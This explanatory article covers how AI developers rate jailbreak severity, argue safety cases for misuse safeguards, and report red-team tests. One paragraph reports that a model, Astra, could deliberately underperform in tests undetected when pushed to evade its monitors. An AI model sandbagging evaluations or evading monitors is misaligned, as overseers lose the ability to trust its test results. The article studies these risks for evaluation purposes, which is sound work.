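Two jailbreaks that take equally long to find can differ greatly in the harm they make possible. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks, which it was developing with partner organisations. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The level depends on scores on four axes:

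- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth is how many different targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill someone needs to turn the known technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

The sum of the four scores sets a provisional level. Reviewers can raise this level, for example if nobody can fix the weakness soon, but cannot lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad or easy it is.

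Anthropic illustrates this with the Log4Shell flaw. Applying the scale's rules to a jailbreak that gets a model to find it gives very different results at two dates:

| Axis | December 2021, when no other tool finds the flaw | Today, when every scanner finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | High | 0 |
| Breadth | 0 if the technique finds only this flaw, higher if it finds others | Not needed |
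| Ease of weaponization | High if the model does most of the work | Not needed |
| Discoverability | 0 if a trusted researcher keeps it secret, the full score if it is public | Not needed |
| Level | Above CJS-0, depending on the details | CJS-0 |

The 2021 column also illustrates why reviewers may raise a level. A secret technique that found only Log4Shell would score zero for both breadth and discoverability, yet it would reveal a critical flaw in software used worldwide. Anthropic gives this kind of output as a reason for a higher level.

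Capability gain will probably cause the most disputes, as in the argument over the jailbreak that led to Fable 5's suspension. A provider benefits from a low score, so an outsider should make or check the comparison with other models and tools.

An older scale from 0DIN handles this differently, giving up to 4 of its 10 points for how many vendors and models a jailbreak affects. The rest depend on how many subjects it works for and how dangerous the answers are. A jailbreak that affects one of five vendors gets only 0.5 of the 2.5 points for vendors. This makes sense for ranking jailbreaks by their threat to the whole industry, but it could understate the danger of one that works only on the most capable model.

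### A safety case for misuse safeguards

Developers still have to connect effort and severity to a decision about whether to release a model. One way is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets one out for an imaginary developer. Its main claim is that the model, with its safeguards, adds less than a chosen amount of expected harm. The attackers it considers are novices who have less than $30,000 and spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

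The developer first measures how much the safeguards slow attackers down. Experts write a set of requests that an attacker would need answered, and red-teamers try to get answers. For each red-teamer, the developer plots the time spent against the number of requests answered. Partial answers get partial credit, depending on how useful they are compared with an unguarded model's answers.

The developer measures bans separately, because red-teamers who kept losing their accounts would have less time to look for jailbreaks. In the main test, the red-teamers keep their accounts, but the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty. A second team works out how large the penalty should be by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks.

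A simple model then turns time into risk:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the average harm from a successful one. f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. Safeguards lower p(t), because work that would have taken 30 days now takes 30 days plus the time needed to get past the safeguards. The developer calculates R with the guarded model and subtracts the risk that would exist without the model.

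Suppose 20 people a year make an attempt, of whom 15 give up after 30 days and five after 100. All the numbers are invented:

| | Success within 30 days | Success within 100 days | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 0% | 1% | 0.05 |
| With the unguarded model | 2% | 10% | 0.80 |
| With the guarded model | 0% | 2% | 0.10 |

In the last row, someone who spends 100 days gets only as far as they would have in 30 days with the unguarded model, because they spend 50 days finding jailbreaks and 20 replacing banned accounts. The model adds 0.75 expected successes per year without safeguards and 0.05 with them. If each success caused $1 billion of damage, the safeguards would reduce the model's expected damage from $750 million to $50 million a year.

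This calculation could become out of date overnight if someone published a universal jailbreak, so Clymer and colleagues simulate that event. In their example, risk rises gradually because novices still need time to finish their attempts, and it crosses the limit after three months. A developer that always repairs its safeguards or restricts access within one month would stay below the limit. The developer also has to keep red-teaming after release, and the red team should be able to buy jailbreaks that criminals could buy.

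### Where the argument is weakest

The one-month repair time is safe only if attacks are slow. A novice's attempt to make a biological weapon would plausibly be slow, but an agent can carry out many steps of a cyberattack in a day. Clymer and colleagues leave fast attacks as an open question, so their argument does not cover jailbreaks like the one AISI found in GPT-5.6, which let the model work through long hacking tasks.

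A slow attack may still succeed if the developer notices the jailbreak late. The three months in the simulation begin when the jailbreak appears, but the one-month deadline begins when the developer identifies the danger. If attackers kept a jailbreak secret for ten weeks, a developer that took another month to fix it would finish too late.

The repair also has to work. AISI kept finding new jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 after OpenAI had fixed earlier ones, so fixing one jailbreak may not make the next much harder to find. The developer can still withdraw the model, as Anthropic did within hours when the government suspended Fable 5, but all legitimate users then lose access too.

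Another premise is that the model adds serious risk only by helping novices. This may hold for a model that knows roughly what an expert knows. It is much harder to defend for a model like GPT-6 Astra, because its hacking ability could also help skilled criminals and state agencies, which have far more than $30,000 to spend. A developer would need a separate argument for these groups, with a stronger red team.

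Clymer and colleagues also assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. In 2025 they could argue that models did not seem able to deceive testers reliably. That argument is weaker now because OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected when researchers pushed it to evade their monitors. This does not mean that Astra does so on its own, but a developer can no longer rely on the model being unable to do it.

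If releases are judged against existing risk, each company could justify its own by pointing to the others, while the total risk stayed high. Suppose another company offers an equally capable model with no effective safeguards. The risk without the first company's model is then already 0.80 successes per year, and releasing the guarded model adds nothing. FAR.AI's $58 result suggests that poorly guarded models already exist.

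Finally, many of the inputs are expert guesses. Nobody knows how many people will attempt such an attack or how long they will persist. Developers can choose cautious values, but the errors multiply. If four factors are each twice as high as they should be, the estimated risk is 16 times too high, and a developer might withhold a model that is safe. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It is still more useful than a claim that safeguards are "robust", because critics can change a number they dispute and calculate how much the estimated risk changes.

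### What a report should state

A sound report of a safeguard test starts with the prompts, settings, grader and scoring rule behind each score. To support a claim about robustness, it should also state:

- the claim, and the attackers it applies to;
- which safeguards were on, and the date of the test;
- how many attempts the testers made, with confidence intervals, and how results changed with more tries;
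- how many people attacked the system, their skill, the hours each spent, and what access and feedback they had;
- what counted as a universal jailbreak, and the severity of everything the testers found;
- the rate of false positives in the same configuration;
- what the developer changed afterwards, and who tested the final version;
- who paid for the test, and what would trigger another one.

A good summary of a test might read like this invented example: "Eight specialists each spent 60 hours attacking the public service, with live feedback from its classifiers. Two found universal jailbreaks, after 31 and 52 hours. The company then retrained its classifiers. The same specialists each spent another 20 hours on the new version, and one of them got a variant to work after nine hours." This sounds worse for the company than "Experts found no universal jailbreak in 500 hours," but it tells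 a reader much more about what an attacker would need.

Published reports meet parts of this standard. OpenAI's system card for Astra gives confidence intervals for its fixed jailbreak tests and shows how resistance falls as attackers make more attempts. Its GPT-5.5 card discloses that AISI could not check the final safeguards. The GPT-5.6 card describes the testers' access in detail, but says only that AISI often needed "hours". It also reports that OpenAI's monitoring system caught 80.6 percent of the high-risk cybersecurity cases in a difficult test set, but does not give the corresponding false positive rate.

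The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, to carry out and document adversarial testing, but it doesn't require them to hire an independent tester. Companies that sign the voluntary code of practice accompanying the Act also agree to have qualified outside evaluators test these models. They don't have to do this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they have searched for a suitable evaluator and failed to find one.
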